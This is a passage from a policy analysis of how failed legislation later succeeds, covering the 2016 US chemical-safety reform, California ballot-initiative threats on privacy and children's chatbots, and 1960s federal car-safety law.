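The weak federal law suited manufacturers until states began passing their own restrictions. More than 30 states restricted individual chemicals, including flame retardants, mercury and BPA, which is used in some plastics. These rules applied to particular products, so a company might have to change a product's ingredients or stop selling it in one state while the original version remained legal in the next.

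Retailers also put pressure on manufacturers. In 2008 Walmart and Toys "R" Us decided to stop selling baby bottles made with BPA, although federal regulators then considered the bottles safe. Manufacturers could challenge a state law in court, but not a store's decision about what to stock. The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, required companies to register chemicals and supply safety data before selling them in Europe. American exporters had to produce much of this data anyway, so a federal requirement to provide it would cost them less than it would have in 1976.

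In 2009, the American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' trade association, published principles for changing the 1976 law. It wanted a federal review that states and customers would trust, and a national rule once the review was complete.

### From Lautenberg's bills to a joint bill

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced bills to replace the law in 2005, 2008, 2010, 2011 and April 2013. They would have moved the burden of proof to manufacturers, requiring them to show with reasonable certainty that a chemical would do no harm. Almost all the support came from Democrats. The 2011 bill got furthest, clearing a Senate committee in 2012 by a party-line vote of 10 to 8, but it never came close to the 60 votes it would probably have needed on the floor.

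In May 2013 Lautenberg changed course and introduced the Chemical Safety Improvement Act with David Vitter of Louisiana, the committee's senior Republican. The joint bill dropped the reversed burden of proof. It kept the 1976 standard of unreasonable risk but required EPA to ignore costs when judging whether a risk was unreasonable. It also broadly preempted state regulation, in some cases blocking new state rules on chemicals that EPA had merely classed as low priority.

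Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Senator Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over the negotiations. Preemption became the hardest issue. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supported a compromise, positions ranged from no preemption, which Senator Barbara Boxer of California wanted, to immediate preemption of all state chemical rules, which some companies wanted. Boxer chaired the committee, and the joint bill expired there at the end of 2014.

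Republicans won the Senate that November, so Boxer lost the committee chair and with it the power to withhold a vote. The committee approved a revised Udall–Vitter bill by 15 votes to 5 in April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new chair may have mattered as much as the new approach. But Lautenberg's earlier bills would have done no better under a Republican chair, and his opponents' willingness to negotiate began with the joint bill.

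### What each side received

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), a staff memo, summarizes many of the federal powers that the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act changed. The most important differences from the earlier law were these:

| Subject | 1976 law | After the 2016 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | Sale allowed after 90 days unless EPA acted | EPA must make a safety finding before sale |
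| Existing chemicals | No duty to review them | EPA must review them by priority, with deadlines |
| Tests | EPA had to issue a formal rule | EPA can also issue an order |
| Judging whether a risk is unreasonable | Costs weighed against harm | Costs excluded |
| Choosing a restriction | "Least burdensome" | Costs considered, but no "least burdensome" test |

The law therefore brought back something close to the approval system that a Senate committee had rejected in 1972. A new chemical could no longer get through just because EPA ran out of time to review it. Lautenberg had also wanted manufacturers to prove a chemical safe with reasonable certainty, but the law did not require this.

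In return, manufacturers got preemption that depends on what EPA has done about each chemical. Under the 1976 law, a federal restriction already displaced many state rules on the same chemical, but EPA issued so few restrictions that this rarely happened. The 2016 law also pauses new state restrictions while EPA studies a chemical, which can take more than three years.

| Stage of EPA's work on a chemical | New state restrictions | Existing state restrictions |
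|---|---|---|
| No evaluation under way | Allowed | Remain |
| Evaluation of a high-priority chemical | Blocked, unless EPA grants a waiver | Remain |
| Unreasonable risk found, but no final rule yet | Allowed | Remain |
| Final finding of no unreasonable risk, or final rule | Generally blocked | Displaced, unless the law spares them |

A final decision displaces state rules only for the uses and risks that EPA considered, and the exemptions are extensive. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) explained that states could keep any restriction adopted before April 22, 2016, and could continue to act under laws in force on August 31, 2003. The second date was chosen to protect California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, and the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act. *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016), by the law firm K&L Gates, calls these two exemptions a critical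 part of the compromise and adds that states may still require companies to disclose which chemicals a product contains.

Late changes gave the states more freedom to regulate. The Congressional Record (2016) shows that the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated were exempt from the pause, so states could restrict them until EPA issued a final rule. Chemicals that manufacturers asked EPA to evaluate were also exempt, so a company could not stop a state bill by requesting a federal study. If a state seeks a waiver during the pause and EPA does not decide within 180 days, the waiver is approved automatically, according to K&L Gates.

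The House passed its first version 398 to 1 in June 2015 and the final compromise 403 to 12 in May 2016. The Senate approved the compromise by voice vote on June 7, and President Obama signed it on June 22. Boxer supported the compromise after winning some of these changes.

Some groups remained opposed. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, said that EPA would still lack the money and the clear legal authority to ban dangerous chemicals quickly. State environmental agencies had objected to preemption during the negotiations. Their national association, ECOS (2016), argued that preemption would reduce states' ability to encourage innovation and to protect people beyond the federal minimum. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, delayed the Senate vote to study the bill's new federal crimes and its effect on state powers.

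### Ten years of the new law

EPA has used its new powers slowly. In January 2026, Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat who had worked on the reform, said that only five of the first ten chemicals had final rules, all of them still in litigation (Tonko 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). The rules included a ban on TCE, an industrial solvent, and a ban on asbestos, which came 35 years after EPA's first asbestos ban.

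In September 2026 the same appeals court that had overturned the asbestos ban struck down one of those rules, EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, another solvent, together with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found EPA's analysis arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence. In 2016 Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test, which made EPA justify rejecting every milder option, but it kept the demanding standard of evidence, so EPA can still lose in court.

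Manufacturers complain mostly about how EPA reviews new chemicals. Richard Engler, a former EPA official who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, said that EPA restricts 85 to 90 percent of them and that reviews are too unpredictable to plan around. Some of his coalition's members now launch products abroad instead. Freedhoff replied that EPA had never had the resources to meet its deadlines. A quarter of the agency's staff had left in the previous year, along with a third of the lawyers who worked on chemicals. Both accounts can be true, since an agency with too few reviewers may work slowly and tend to impose a standard restriction.

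The slow pace has also limited what industry got from the bargain, because manufacturers had agreed to preemption that follows federal action. Bloomberg Law's *Practitioner Insights* (2017) predicted that preemption would take years to have an effect, since EPA would evaluate only about 20 of the thousands of chemicals on the market at a time. In March 2026, *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, still described an expanding body of state restrictions.

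The 2016 law gave industry an opportunity to renegotiate because EPA's authority to charge companies fees expired after ten years. The fees pay for about a quarter of the new chemicals program. In early 2026, Republicans on the House and Senate committees released draft bills that would have renewed the fees, for 10 years in the House version and 20 in the Senate's, while also changing the law. EPA can now restrict a new chemical if it may present an unreasonable risk. In several places, the drafts would have allowed restrictions only if harm was "more likely than not".

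Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, objected that EPA would then be powerless against a chemical with a 45 percent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler answered that EPA in practice demands about 99 percent confidence that a chemical is safe, and that Congress should set a clearer line. His complaint about unpredictable decisions is reasonable, but the proposed line would make chemicals about which little is known the hardest to regulate, because EPA would have to prove a probability before it had the data. Critics of the House bill had identified the same problem in 1976.

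Tonko supported renewing the fees but refused to treat them as "a political chit" to trade for industry's reforms. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). With elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments. A temporary spending law signed on September 2 extended the fees only until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

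Democrats won both chambers in November. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes. In 1976, the prospect of a less friendly government encouraged industry to settle. In 2026, the law's defenders expect to gain seats in January, so they have little reason to make concessions in December.

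### When AI developers might accept such a trade

AI developers would make concessions in exchange for relief from state laws only if they found those laws burdensome enough. Chemical makers faced bans that could stop the sale of a product in a state. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois contain no such bans, and a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. Pressure for a federal bargain would be stronger if states began to restrict what models may do, or if their requirements directly conflicted.

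AI companies would also have no reason to accept serious federal duties if they expected Congress or the courts to remove state laws without imposing such duties. Chemical companies could not count on this, because the Senate's 60-vote threshold made it unlikely that Congress would simply override the states. They had also tried living with a weak federal law and found that states and retailers acted anyway.

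Chemical makers wanted EPA's judgment partly because shoppers and stores had stopped trusting the companies' own. A federal review of AI models would likewise be worth more to developers if it also reassured customers, insurers and foreign governments. Developers would need to think this commercial benefit was worth the risk of an unfavorable finding.

The chemical law's timetable would not suit AI. A three-year evaluation is tolerable for a solvent that has been on sale for decades, but developers replace their leading models within months. If states had to wait while a federal agency studied each model, the model would often be obsolete before the study ended, and no government would have regulated it in the meantime. To be workable, preemption would have to apply to a type of risk or a particular duty, such as incident reporting, and begin only once the federal rule was in force. Supporters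 would also need secure funding for the agency, since a fee that expires gives industry another chance to renegotiate the deal.

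## Threatening a ballot measure: privacy and children's chatbots in California

Chemical manufacturers agreed to bargain because they disliked the state laws they already faced. In some states, a sponsor can put similar pressure on opponents by threatening to take a stricter law to the voters. Supporters of privacy bills did this successfully in California in 2003 and 2018. A children's advocacy group tried the same tactic after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on AI chatbots in October 2025.

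### How the threat works

An initiative is a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. If voters approve it, it takes effect without a vote of the legislature, and the governor can't veto it. In California, the sponsor files the text with the attorney general and then has 180 days to collect signatures. An initiative proposing a statute needed 546,651 signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The text is usually stricter than anything the legislature would pass, and while the signatures are being collected, the sponsor tells legislators what bill would be an acceptable substitute.

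Opponents then have to compare that bill with the initiative instead of with existing law. Suppose current law is at 0 on a scale of strictness, the initiative is at 8, and it has a 60 percent chance of passing. Without a deal, both sides can expect an average result of 4.8. If each side would give up one point to avoid a campaign, opponents should accept any bill up to 5.8 and the sponsor should accept any bill above 3.8. If the chance of passing falls to 30 percent, both sides gain from any bill between 1.4 and 3.4. Favorable polls therefore affect the terms of a deal as well as the chance of getting one.

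Opponents also worry that they won't be able to change the law later. California's legislature needs another public vote to amend an initiative statute, unless the initiative allows amendment without one. A company that expects to seek amendments may therefore prefer an ordinary statute to an initiative with the same requirements.

Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative until it formally qualifies, 131 days before the general election. After that, it stays on the ballot whatever the legislature does. A cautious sponsor won't withdraw in return for a promise, so the legislature has to pass the substitute and the governor has to sign it before the deadline.

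Filing an initiative costs only $2,000, so filing alone puts little pressure on opponents. Ballotpedia records that in December 2025 one Californian filed a measure to create an AI safety commission, then withdrew it three weeks after the state cleared it for signature gathering. A serious threat requires millions of dollars for paid signature gatherers, with enough left for a campaign. Opponents must also believe the sponsor will withdraw the measure if they agree to a bill, since otherwise they gain nothing by conceding.

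Only 21 states let citizens propose statutes by initiative. New York, Texas and Virginia do not, and there is no national initiative, so advocates cannot use this threat against Congress. The threat is also weaker in states such as Colorado and Massachusetts, where legislators can freely amend an initiative statute after voters approve it.

### Financial privacy in 2003

A 1999 federal law let banks share customers' information with outside companies unless the customer objected, but allowed states to set stricter rules. California legislators tried to require banks to get the customer's permission first. Their bills failed repeatedly from 2000 on, against heavy lobbying by banks and insurers. State Senator Jackie Speier's SB 773 passed the Senate in 2001 and died in the Assembly in 2002.

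Speier tried again with SB 1, and an Assembly committee blocked it in the summer of 2003. By then her ally Chris Larsen, who ran the online lender E-Loan, had put about $1 million into a stricter initiative, and its supporters had collected some 600,000 signatures, more than the 373,816 they needed. They threatened to submit the signatures unless the legislature acted that August. The main financial companies dropped their opposition, the legislature passed SB 1, and Governor Gray Davis signed it before the end of the month. Davis faced a recall election in October, which gave him his own reasons to sign a popular bill but doesn't explain why the companies stopped opposing it.

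SB 1 required financial companies to get customers' permission before sharing their information with outsiders, but it only gave customers a right to object to sharing with affiliates (companies under common ownership). It also gave the industry a single state standard by displacing the stricter privacy ordinances that several Bay Area governments had passed. Banks challenged the affiliate rule, and a federal appeals court eventually held that federal credit reporting law preempted part of it. An initiative would have been just as exposed to that challenge, since voters can't override federal law either.

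### The California Consumer Privacy Act

In the spring of 2017, Congress repealed federal rules that would have required internet providers to get permission before using or selling customers' browsing histories. Assemblymember Ed Chau responded with AB 375, which would have imposed a similar requirement in California. Google, Facebook, and telephone and cable companies opposed the bill, and the state Senate ended its session that September without voting on it.

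Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, was already preparing an initiative that covered far more companies. He spent about $3 million on it and submitted roughly 629,000 signatures, more than the 365,880 required. Technology and telecommunications companies began raising money to fight it. In March 2018, news outlets reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, which made a campaign against the privacy initiative harder to win.

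On June 21, 2018, legislators replaced the text of AB 375 with a general privacy law negotiated with Mactaggart and drawn mostly from the initiative. Using a bill that had already passed the Assembly saved time. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously on June 28, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw the initiative, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it that afternoon.

Mactaggart's largest concession was the private right of action. His initiative would have let consumers sue over any violation and collect at least $1,000 each time, without proving a loss. The California Consumer Privacy Act confined private suits to certain data breaches, with damages of $100 to $750 per consumer, and left enforcement against other violations to the attorney general. He also gave up a clause that would have required a 70 percent vote of each chamber to amend the law. In exchange, the statute let consumers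 have a business delete the information it had collected from them, a right his initiative had not included.

The first of these concessions proved hard to reverse. In 2019 a bill to let consumers sue over other violations died in a Senate committee, while business groups backed a series of bills to narrow the law. Mactaggart concluded that the law was not safe while the legislature could amend it freely, so he proposed a second ballot measure. Voters approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020, with 56 percent in favor. The measure created a privacy agency with guaranteed funding and lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further the measure's purpose. It did not restore the broad right to sue. The ACLU of California opposed it, arguing among other things that it let companies charge people more for protecting their privacy.

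A sponsor who keeps enough money and public support for another campaign can therefore use an initiative to defend a law as well as to obtain one. Companies that negotiate with such a sponsor should expect the agreement to last only as long as they do not try to change it.

### A vetoed chatbot bill goes to the ballot

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing human relationship. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored it. Under the text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), companies could have offered such a chatbot to anyone under 18 only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of conduct, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit conversation, and putting agreement with the child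 ahead of accuracy or safety. The bill's findings cited lawsuits over the suicides of two boys, aged 14 and 16, and attributed the harm to deliberate design choices.

Business groups said that no general-purpose chatbot could pass this test. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) reprints their argument that ordinary advice on healthy eating might encourage an eating disorder that a child had not mentioned. They also asked how a chatbot that must never put a child's wishes ahead of the facts should answer a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. They predicted that companies would respond by barring all minors.

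Newsom largely agreed. In his veto message he called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent", but he thought restrictions this broad might in effect ban minors from using conversational AI, which he believed they needed to learn to use safely. He had just signed SB 243, a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla that required chatbot companies to have suicide-prevention protocols and remind minors that they were talking to a machine. He promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

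Common Sense Media filed an initiative a week after the veto. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes it as going beyond AB 1064, with a four-level system for classifying the risks of children's AI products, mandatory safety audits and a right for injured minors to sue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had lobbied against AB 1064. On December 5, it filed a competing initiative, which CalMatters (2026) found largely reflected existing law. Under the terms of both measures, whichever got more votes would cancel the other.

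A rival measure is a good defense against this kind of threat. It gives voters a milder option and may confuse them into rejecting both, and a company like OpenAI can easily outspend an advocacy group. On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the new measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop targeting advertising at children, and that the attorney general would enforce it. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, reported that the merged measure dropped the right to sue and that the sponsors might withdraw it if legislators acted.

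Other child-safety advocates disliked the merged measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. One critic told LAist that lawmakers could not easily respond to new dangers because changing the measure would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. That same difficulty of amending an initiative had helped privacy advocates in 2018.

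The sponsors halted their campaign, and the measure did not qualify by the June 25 deadline. By then, Padilla's SB 1119 was moving through the legislature, with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks as joint authors. It passed on August 31, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on September 10. Its authors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose death AB 1064 had cited.

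### What changed between AB 1064 and SB 1119

SB 1119 was a second attempt at AB 1064 because it kept a list of harmful outputs that companies must prevent, and a right for injured children to sue. The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), otherwise differs a great deal:

| Provision | AB 1064, vetoed | SB 1119, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal conversations | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship (SB 243's definition) |
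| Age of users | Actual knowledge at first; from 2027, a reasonable determination | Use an age signal from the device or app store, or protect all users as children |
| Harmful outputs | No access for minors unless the chatbot is not foreseeably capable of six kinds | "Reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds |
| Default settings | None required | One hour per session and two hours a day, no push notifications, limits on memory; only a parent can change them |
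| Risk assessment | None required | Before each new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Audits | None | First due by 2029, then every two years; companies with revenue below $500 million exempt until 2032 |
| Civil penalties | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Right to sue | Any violation that causes actual harm; actual and punitive damages | Violations of the main safety rules that cause actual harm; actual damages |

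SB 1119 responds directly to Newsom's veto by replacing "not foreseeably capable" with a less strict standard, "reasonable measures". A company can offer a chatbot that might occasionally say something harmful, as long as it has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The bill also expands the list of harmful outputs to include romantic talk, claims to be conscious and excessive flattery.

The audits resemble those removed from Senator Wiener's SB 53. They check whether a company's policies meet the law and whether the company follows them. Companies must publish a short summary and send a fuller one to the attorney general, who can demand the full report "for cause". In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) described an earlier, stronger version, with annual audits and full reports sent automatically to the attorney general. The trade group TechNet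 opposed the audits and noted that legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 243 the year before.

The right to sue shrank even more. The last amendments removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Under the final law, a family claiming emotional harm has to show serious distress, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue over a missing audit or risk assessment. SB 1119 also replaced SB 243's rules for users known to be minors, which had set minimum damages of $1,000 per violation, with rules that set no minimum.

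The private right to sue that survived in SB 1119 was still unusual. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement entirely to public officials. The merged initiative had no such right either, so the critics who wanted the legislature to write the rules got a better result for injured families than the ballot measure would have given them.

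### How much the ballot threat explains

The initiative clearly influenced the content of SB 1119. AB 1064 contained no audits, risk assessments or parental controls. The Assembly committee wrote that the new bill was meant to build on the initiative's framework, and the bill's provisions on age, privacy and audits follow the same outline. The initiative also publicly committed OpenAI to rules of this kind. The company endorsed SB 1119 on the day it passed, and O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented the bill as a continuation of OpenAI's work on the ballot measure.

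The threat of a ballot measure explains the passage of SB 1119 less well than that of the 2018 privacy law. In 2018, legislators acted on the last possible day, but in 2026 they passed SB 1119 more than two months after the deadline. Opponents no longer had to fear a vote that November, though sponsors could still have threatened one for 2028. This may be why amendments in the final week removed so much of the bill's right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* relayed a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had sought to speak with the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke, and nobody has shown that OpenAI obtained the amendments.

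Newsom had also promised a new bill before anyone filed an initiative. The reported deaths and lawsuits added to the pressure for a law, although Newsom already knew of the Raine case when he vetoed AB 1064. More cases followed, and by March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, according to EPIC. By then, 42 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about harm to children. Some companies also changed their products before SB 1119 passed, which left them less to change under a new law. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two weeks before the bill passed.

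Other legislation suggests that demand for such laws was strong enough without an initiative. New York has no initiative process, yet it had recently passed a chatbot bill that built on AB 1064's language, according to the Assembly committee. Newsom signed several other child-safety bills on the same day as SB 1119. One of them restricts social media for users under 16, and he approved it over the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

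California would probably have enacted some chatbot law in 2026 even if Common Sense Media had never filed its measure. The initiative mainly widened that law and won over a powerful opponent early. The case that a ballot threat made the difference is much stronger for 2003 and 2018, when companies that had blocked a bill for months or years dropped their opposition as a deadline approached.

### The objection about money and haste

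Critics object that this method gives rich people and companies a privilege other citizens lack. Larsen, Mactaggart and OpenAI could pay for a credible threat, while most groups with a failed bill cannot. Industry can also use the method against regulation. On the day in 2018 that California enacted its privacy law, soft-drink companies withdrew an initiative that would have made local taxes much harder to pass. In return, the legislature banned new local soda taxes until 2031, although many legislators said they disliked the bargain.

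The deadline also leads to poor drafting. Legislators had one week to consider the final text of the Consumer Privacy Act, and rejecting it would have left the initiative on the ballot. The act contained enough errors that, within about two months, the legislature passed a bill to correct some of them. Consumer groups that were not part of the negotiations between Mactaggart and the legislature had little chance to change the result.

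Defenders can reply that money already influences the ordinary process. Banks and internet companies had spent heavily to stop earlier privacy bills, often in committees that few voters were watching. An initiative at least requires hundreds of thousands of signatures, and it is a weak threat if the public doesn't support it. A flawed statute passed in haste is also easier to repair than a flawed initiative, and the Consumer Privacy Act did not take effect until January 2020, which left time for corrections.

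The reply about haste is convincing when the initiative would otherwise pass, and sponsors can reduce the problem further by starting negotiations months before the deadline. The reply about money is weaker. Public support limits which threats succeed, but wealthy sponsors still choose which popular causes to back with a threat, and they decide privately what to give up in return for withdrawing an initiative. In January 2026, Common Sense Media gave up families' right to sue in its agreement with OpenAI without a vote by those families.

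## Accidents and scandals: car safety bills since 1956

An accident or a scandal can revive a failed bill, but sponsors can't choose when one happens, as they can with the threat of a ballot measure. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which brought federal safety standards to all new cars, followed ten years of hearings, failed bills and minor laws. It passed with no recorded votes against it, less than six months after General Motors admitted investigating one of its critics. Later scandals over tires and accelerators had less predictable results.

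### What an event needs to find in place

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three streams that run largely independently. Officials notice problems, specialists work out remedies, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and a proposal has an unusually good chance of passing. Windows soon close because attention moves to other issues. This leaves little time to invent a remedy, so the proposals that pass are usually ones specialists have been refining for years.

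A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or scandal that draws public and official attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) also requires that the event be fairly rare, that its harm fall on a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Birkland found that the effect of a disaster depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Earthquakes helped scientists and engineers who already had proposals. Hurricane policy had no comparable group of advocates, and hurricanes led to less debate about new policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock over oil spill liability that had lasted since the 1970s.

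A failed bill can leave behind a drafted remedy, a committed sponsor and a committee with jurisdiction that has already heard the arguments. Legislators then have much of what they need to act when a focusing event, such as an accident or scandal, draws attention to the problem. Car safety had all three by the mid-1960s, but it lacked a focusing event. Crashes killed about 130 Americans a day in 1964, but mostly one or two at a time and in different places.

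### Roberts's bills

In June 1956 a House committee put Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, in charge of a new subcommittee on traffic safety. Roberts believed in states' rights, but that year he also won a law, over industry objections, requiring refrigerators to open from the inside so that children could not suffocate in abandoned ones. His subcommittee heard hundreds of witnesses. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the subcommittee made 19 recommendations in its first report but declined to propose federal regulation. It warned that demand for action by Congress would grow if the states kept lagging.

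In 1958 Roberts went further and proposed that all new cars carry "reasonable safety devices" chosen by the Secretary of Commerce. Members introduced about 50 traffic safety measures in that Congress. Four became law, but none of those four regulated the design of cars.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Safety devices on all new cars | Not enacted |
| 1958 | Permission for states to make joint agreements on traffic safety | Enacted, but no state had used it by mid-1960 |
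| 1959 | Safety devices on cars the federal government buys | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| 1962 | Standards for brake fluid | Enacted |
| 1963 | Standards for seat belts | Enacted |
| 1964 | Safety devices on cars the federal government buys | Enacted |
| 1965 | Loss of highway money for states without a safety program | Enacted without the penalty |
| 1966 | Safety standards for all new vehicles | Enacted |

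Opponents argued that safety depended mainly on drivers and that the states should regulate them. Harlow Curtice, president of General Motors and chairman of President Eisenhower's traffic safety committee, complained in 1957 of "unrealistic critics" who wanted radical changes in car design. He thought enforcement and driver education needed more attention, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 3* (2024), part of a history of highway safety.

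Carmakers also said that customers did not want safety equipment. Chrysler's dealers reported in 1959 that fewer than 1 percent of buyers asked for seat belts. Representative Charles Bennett of Florida argued that if safety did not sell, a company that added it would lose customers to cheaper or faster cars, so only a rule binding every manufacturer would work. The evidence on demand was mixed, since buyers had taken up Ford's optional padding and seat belts unusually quickly in 1956.

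By 1959 Roberts had narrowed his main bill to cars bought by the federal government, hoping that their safety equipment would then become standard on other cars. The General Services Administration, which bought about 10,000 vehicles a year, said it already had the power to order such equipment. Roberts agreed, but pointed out that it had never done so. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 4* (2024) also quotes Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former New York state official and later a senator, who wrote that year that no organization would lobby for Roberts's bill. The American Medical Association testified for it that summer, but the Senate did not pass it.

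The small laws of the next few years met less resistance because they required little of carmakers. The University of Alabama Law Library credits Roberts with sponsoring federal seat-belt standards, and his subcommittee held a hearing on them in August 1962. The resulting law regulated the quality of belts on sale but did not require anyone to install them. Congress finally enacted the rule on government cars in August 1964. The following June, the General Services Administration published a list of 17 requirements, including padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems.

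Roberts could not build on it in Congress because he had lost his seat in November 1964, when Barry Goldwater's popularity in Alabama led to the defeat of five Democratic incumbents. The senators who took over the campaign for car safety inherited a tested principle and a list of equipment.

### The hearings, the book and the detectives

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat who had campaigned against speeding as governor, opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. His subcommittee could investigate the government's role, but the Commerce Committee, under Warren Magnuson, had jurisdiction over car safety bills. Over the next year Ribicoff's subcommittee held 11 hearings and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

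Ribicoff began with the death toll, which had risen from about 38,000 in 1961 to nearly 48,000 in 1964. Deaths per mile had fallen by half since 1940, which the National Safety Council, a private organization that promoted careful driving, treated as progress, though deaths per person had barely changed. But deaths per mile had begun to rise after 1961, which undercut the claim that existing methods were working.

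One of Moynihan's consultants, a young lawyer named Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers knew how to make crashes more survivable but put style and cost first. In the first chapter, he accused General Motors of selling a car that was prone to roll over, the Chevrolet Corvair. Nader told Ribicoff's subcommittee in February 1966 that cars should protect people even when drivers made mistakes, because design was easier to control than behavior. The National Safety Council replied that Nader had presented only one side and had neglected the need to get people to wear seat belts. The point about seat belts was fair, since better interiors do less for people who are thrown around inside the car or out of it.

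Nader's book sold steadily until General Motors' investigation of him became public and made him famous. The day after he testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building, and a guard's report of the incident reached the subcommittee's staff. On March 9, the company admitted that it had ordered an investigation. Detectives had questioned Nader's acquaintances about his private life. Women had also approached him in what he thought were attempts to compromise him, though the company denied using them. On March 22, James Roche, the president of General Motors, apologized at a televised hearing. Weingroff (2021) reports in *A Moment in Time* that when Nader sued, a recording emerged in which the company's lawyer told a detective that the company wanted "to shut him up". General Motors settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing.

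### A stronger bill than the president's

President Johnson had sent Congress his own bill on March 2. It allowed but did not require the Secretary of Commerce to set safety standards, and Ribicoff objected. In June, Magnuson's committee made the standards mandatory and set deadlines for them. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 the next day, and in August the House voted 371 to 0 for a version that also covered used vehicles, according to the University of Delaware Library. The House passed the final text 365 to 0, the Senate passed it by voice vote, and Johnson signed it on September 9.

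The act went well beyond what Roberts had asked for in 1958. It covered tires as well as vehicles, made manufacturers notify owners of safety defects, and allowed fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A companion law restored a penalty that negotiators had removed in 1965: states without a safety program could lose highway money. Sponsors of the weak 1965 law could now cite its record as evidence for a stronger one. The House committee behind the companion law argued that a year of voluntary standards had produced no meaningful progress.

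This sequence is unusual among second attempts, which more often lose content. The carmakers' position changed as the bill grew. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) reprints an account by Helen Kahn of *Automotive News*, who wrote that the industry at first wanted no bill. It then proposed that a commission of state officials set standards, with discretionary powers for the Secretary. After the publicity about Nader, it accepted mandatory federal standards but still wanted a large role for the commission.

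Industry won only a right for the commission to be consulted, but it did get a single national standard, because the act barred states from setting different standards for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. Johnson had argued that the alternative was "50 different standards for 50 different states". The act capped fines at $400,000 for a related series of violations, a small sum for General Motors, and did not require manufacturers to repair defects for free until Congress amended it in 1974.

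### How much the scandal explains

Johnson proposed a bill a week before General Motors admitted anything, so the scandal cannot explain why there was one. The number of deaths cannot explain it alone either, because crashes had killed nearly 40,000 people a year in 1956 and 1957, when Roberts's early efforts failed. The toll then fell in 1958, which made the case for federal action less pressing. By 1966 it had risen for several years, and officials could no longer say that safety campaigns were controlling it.

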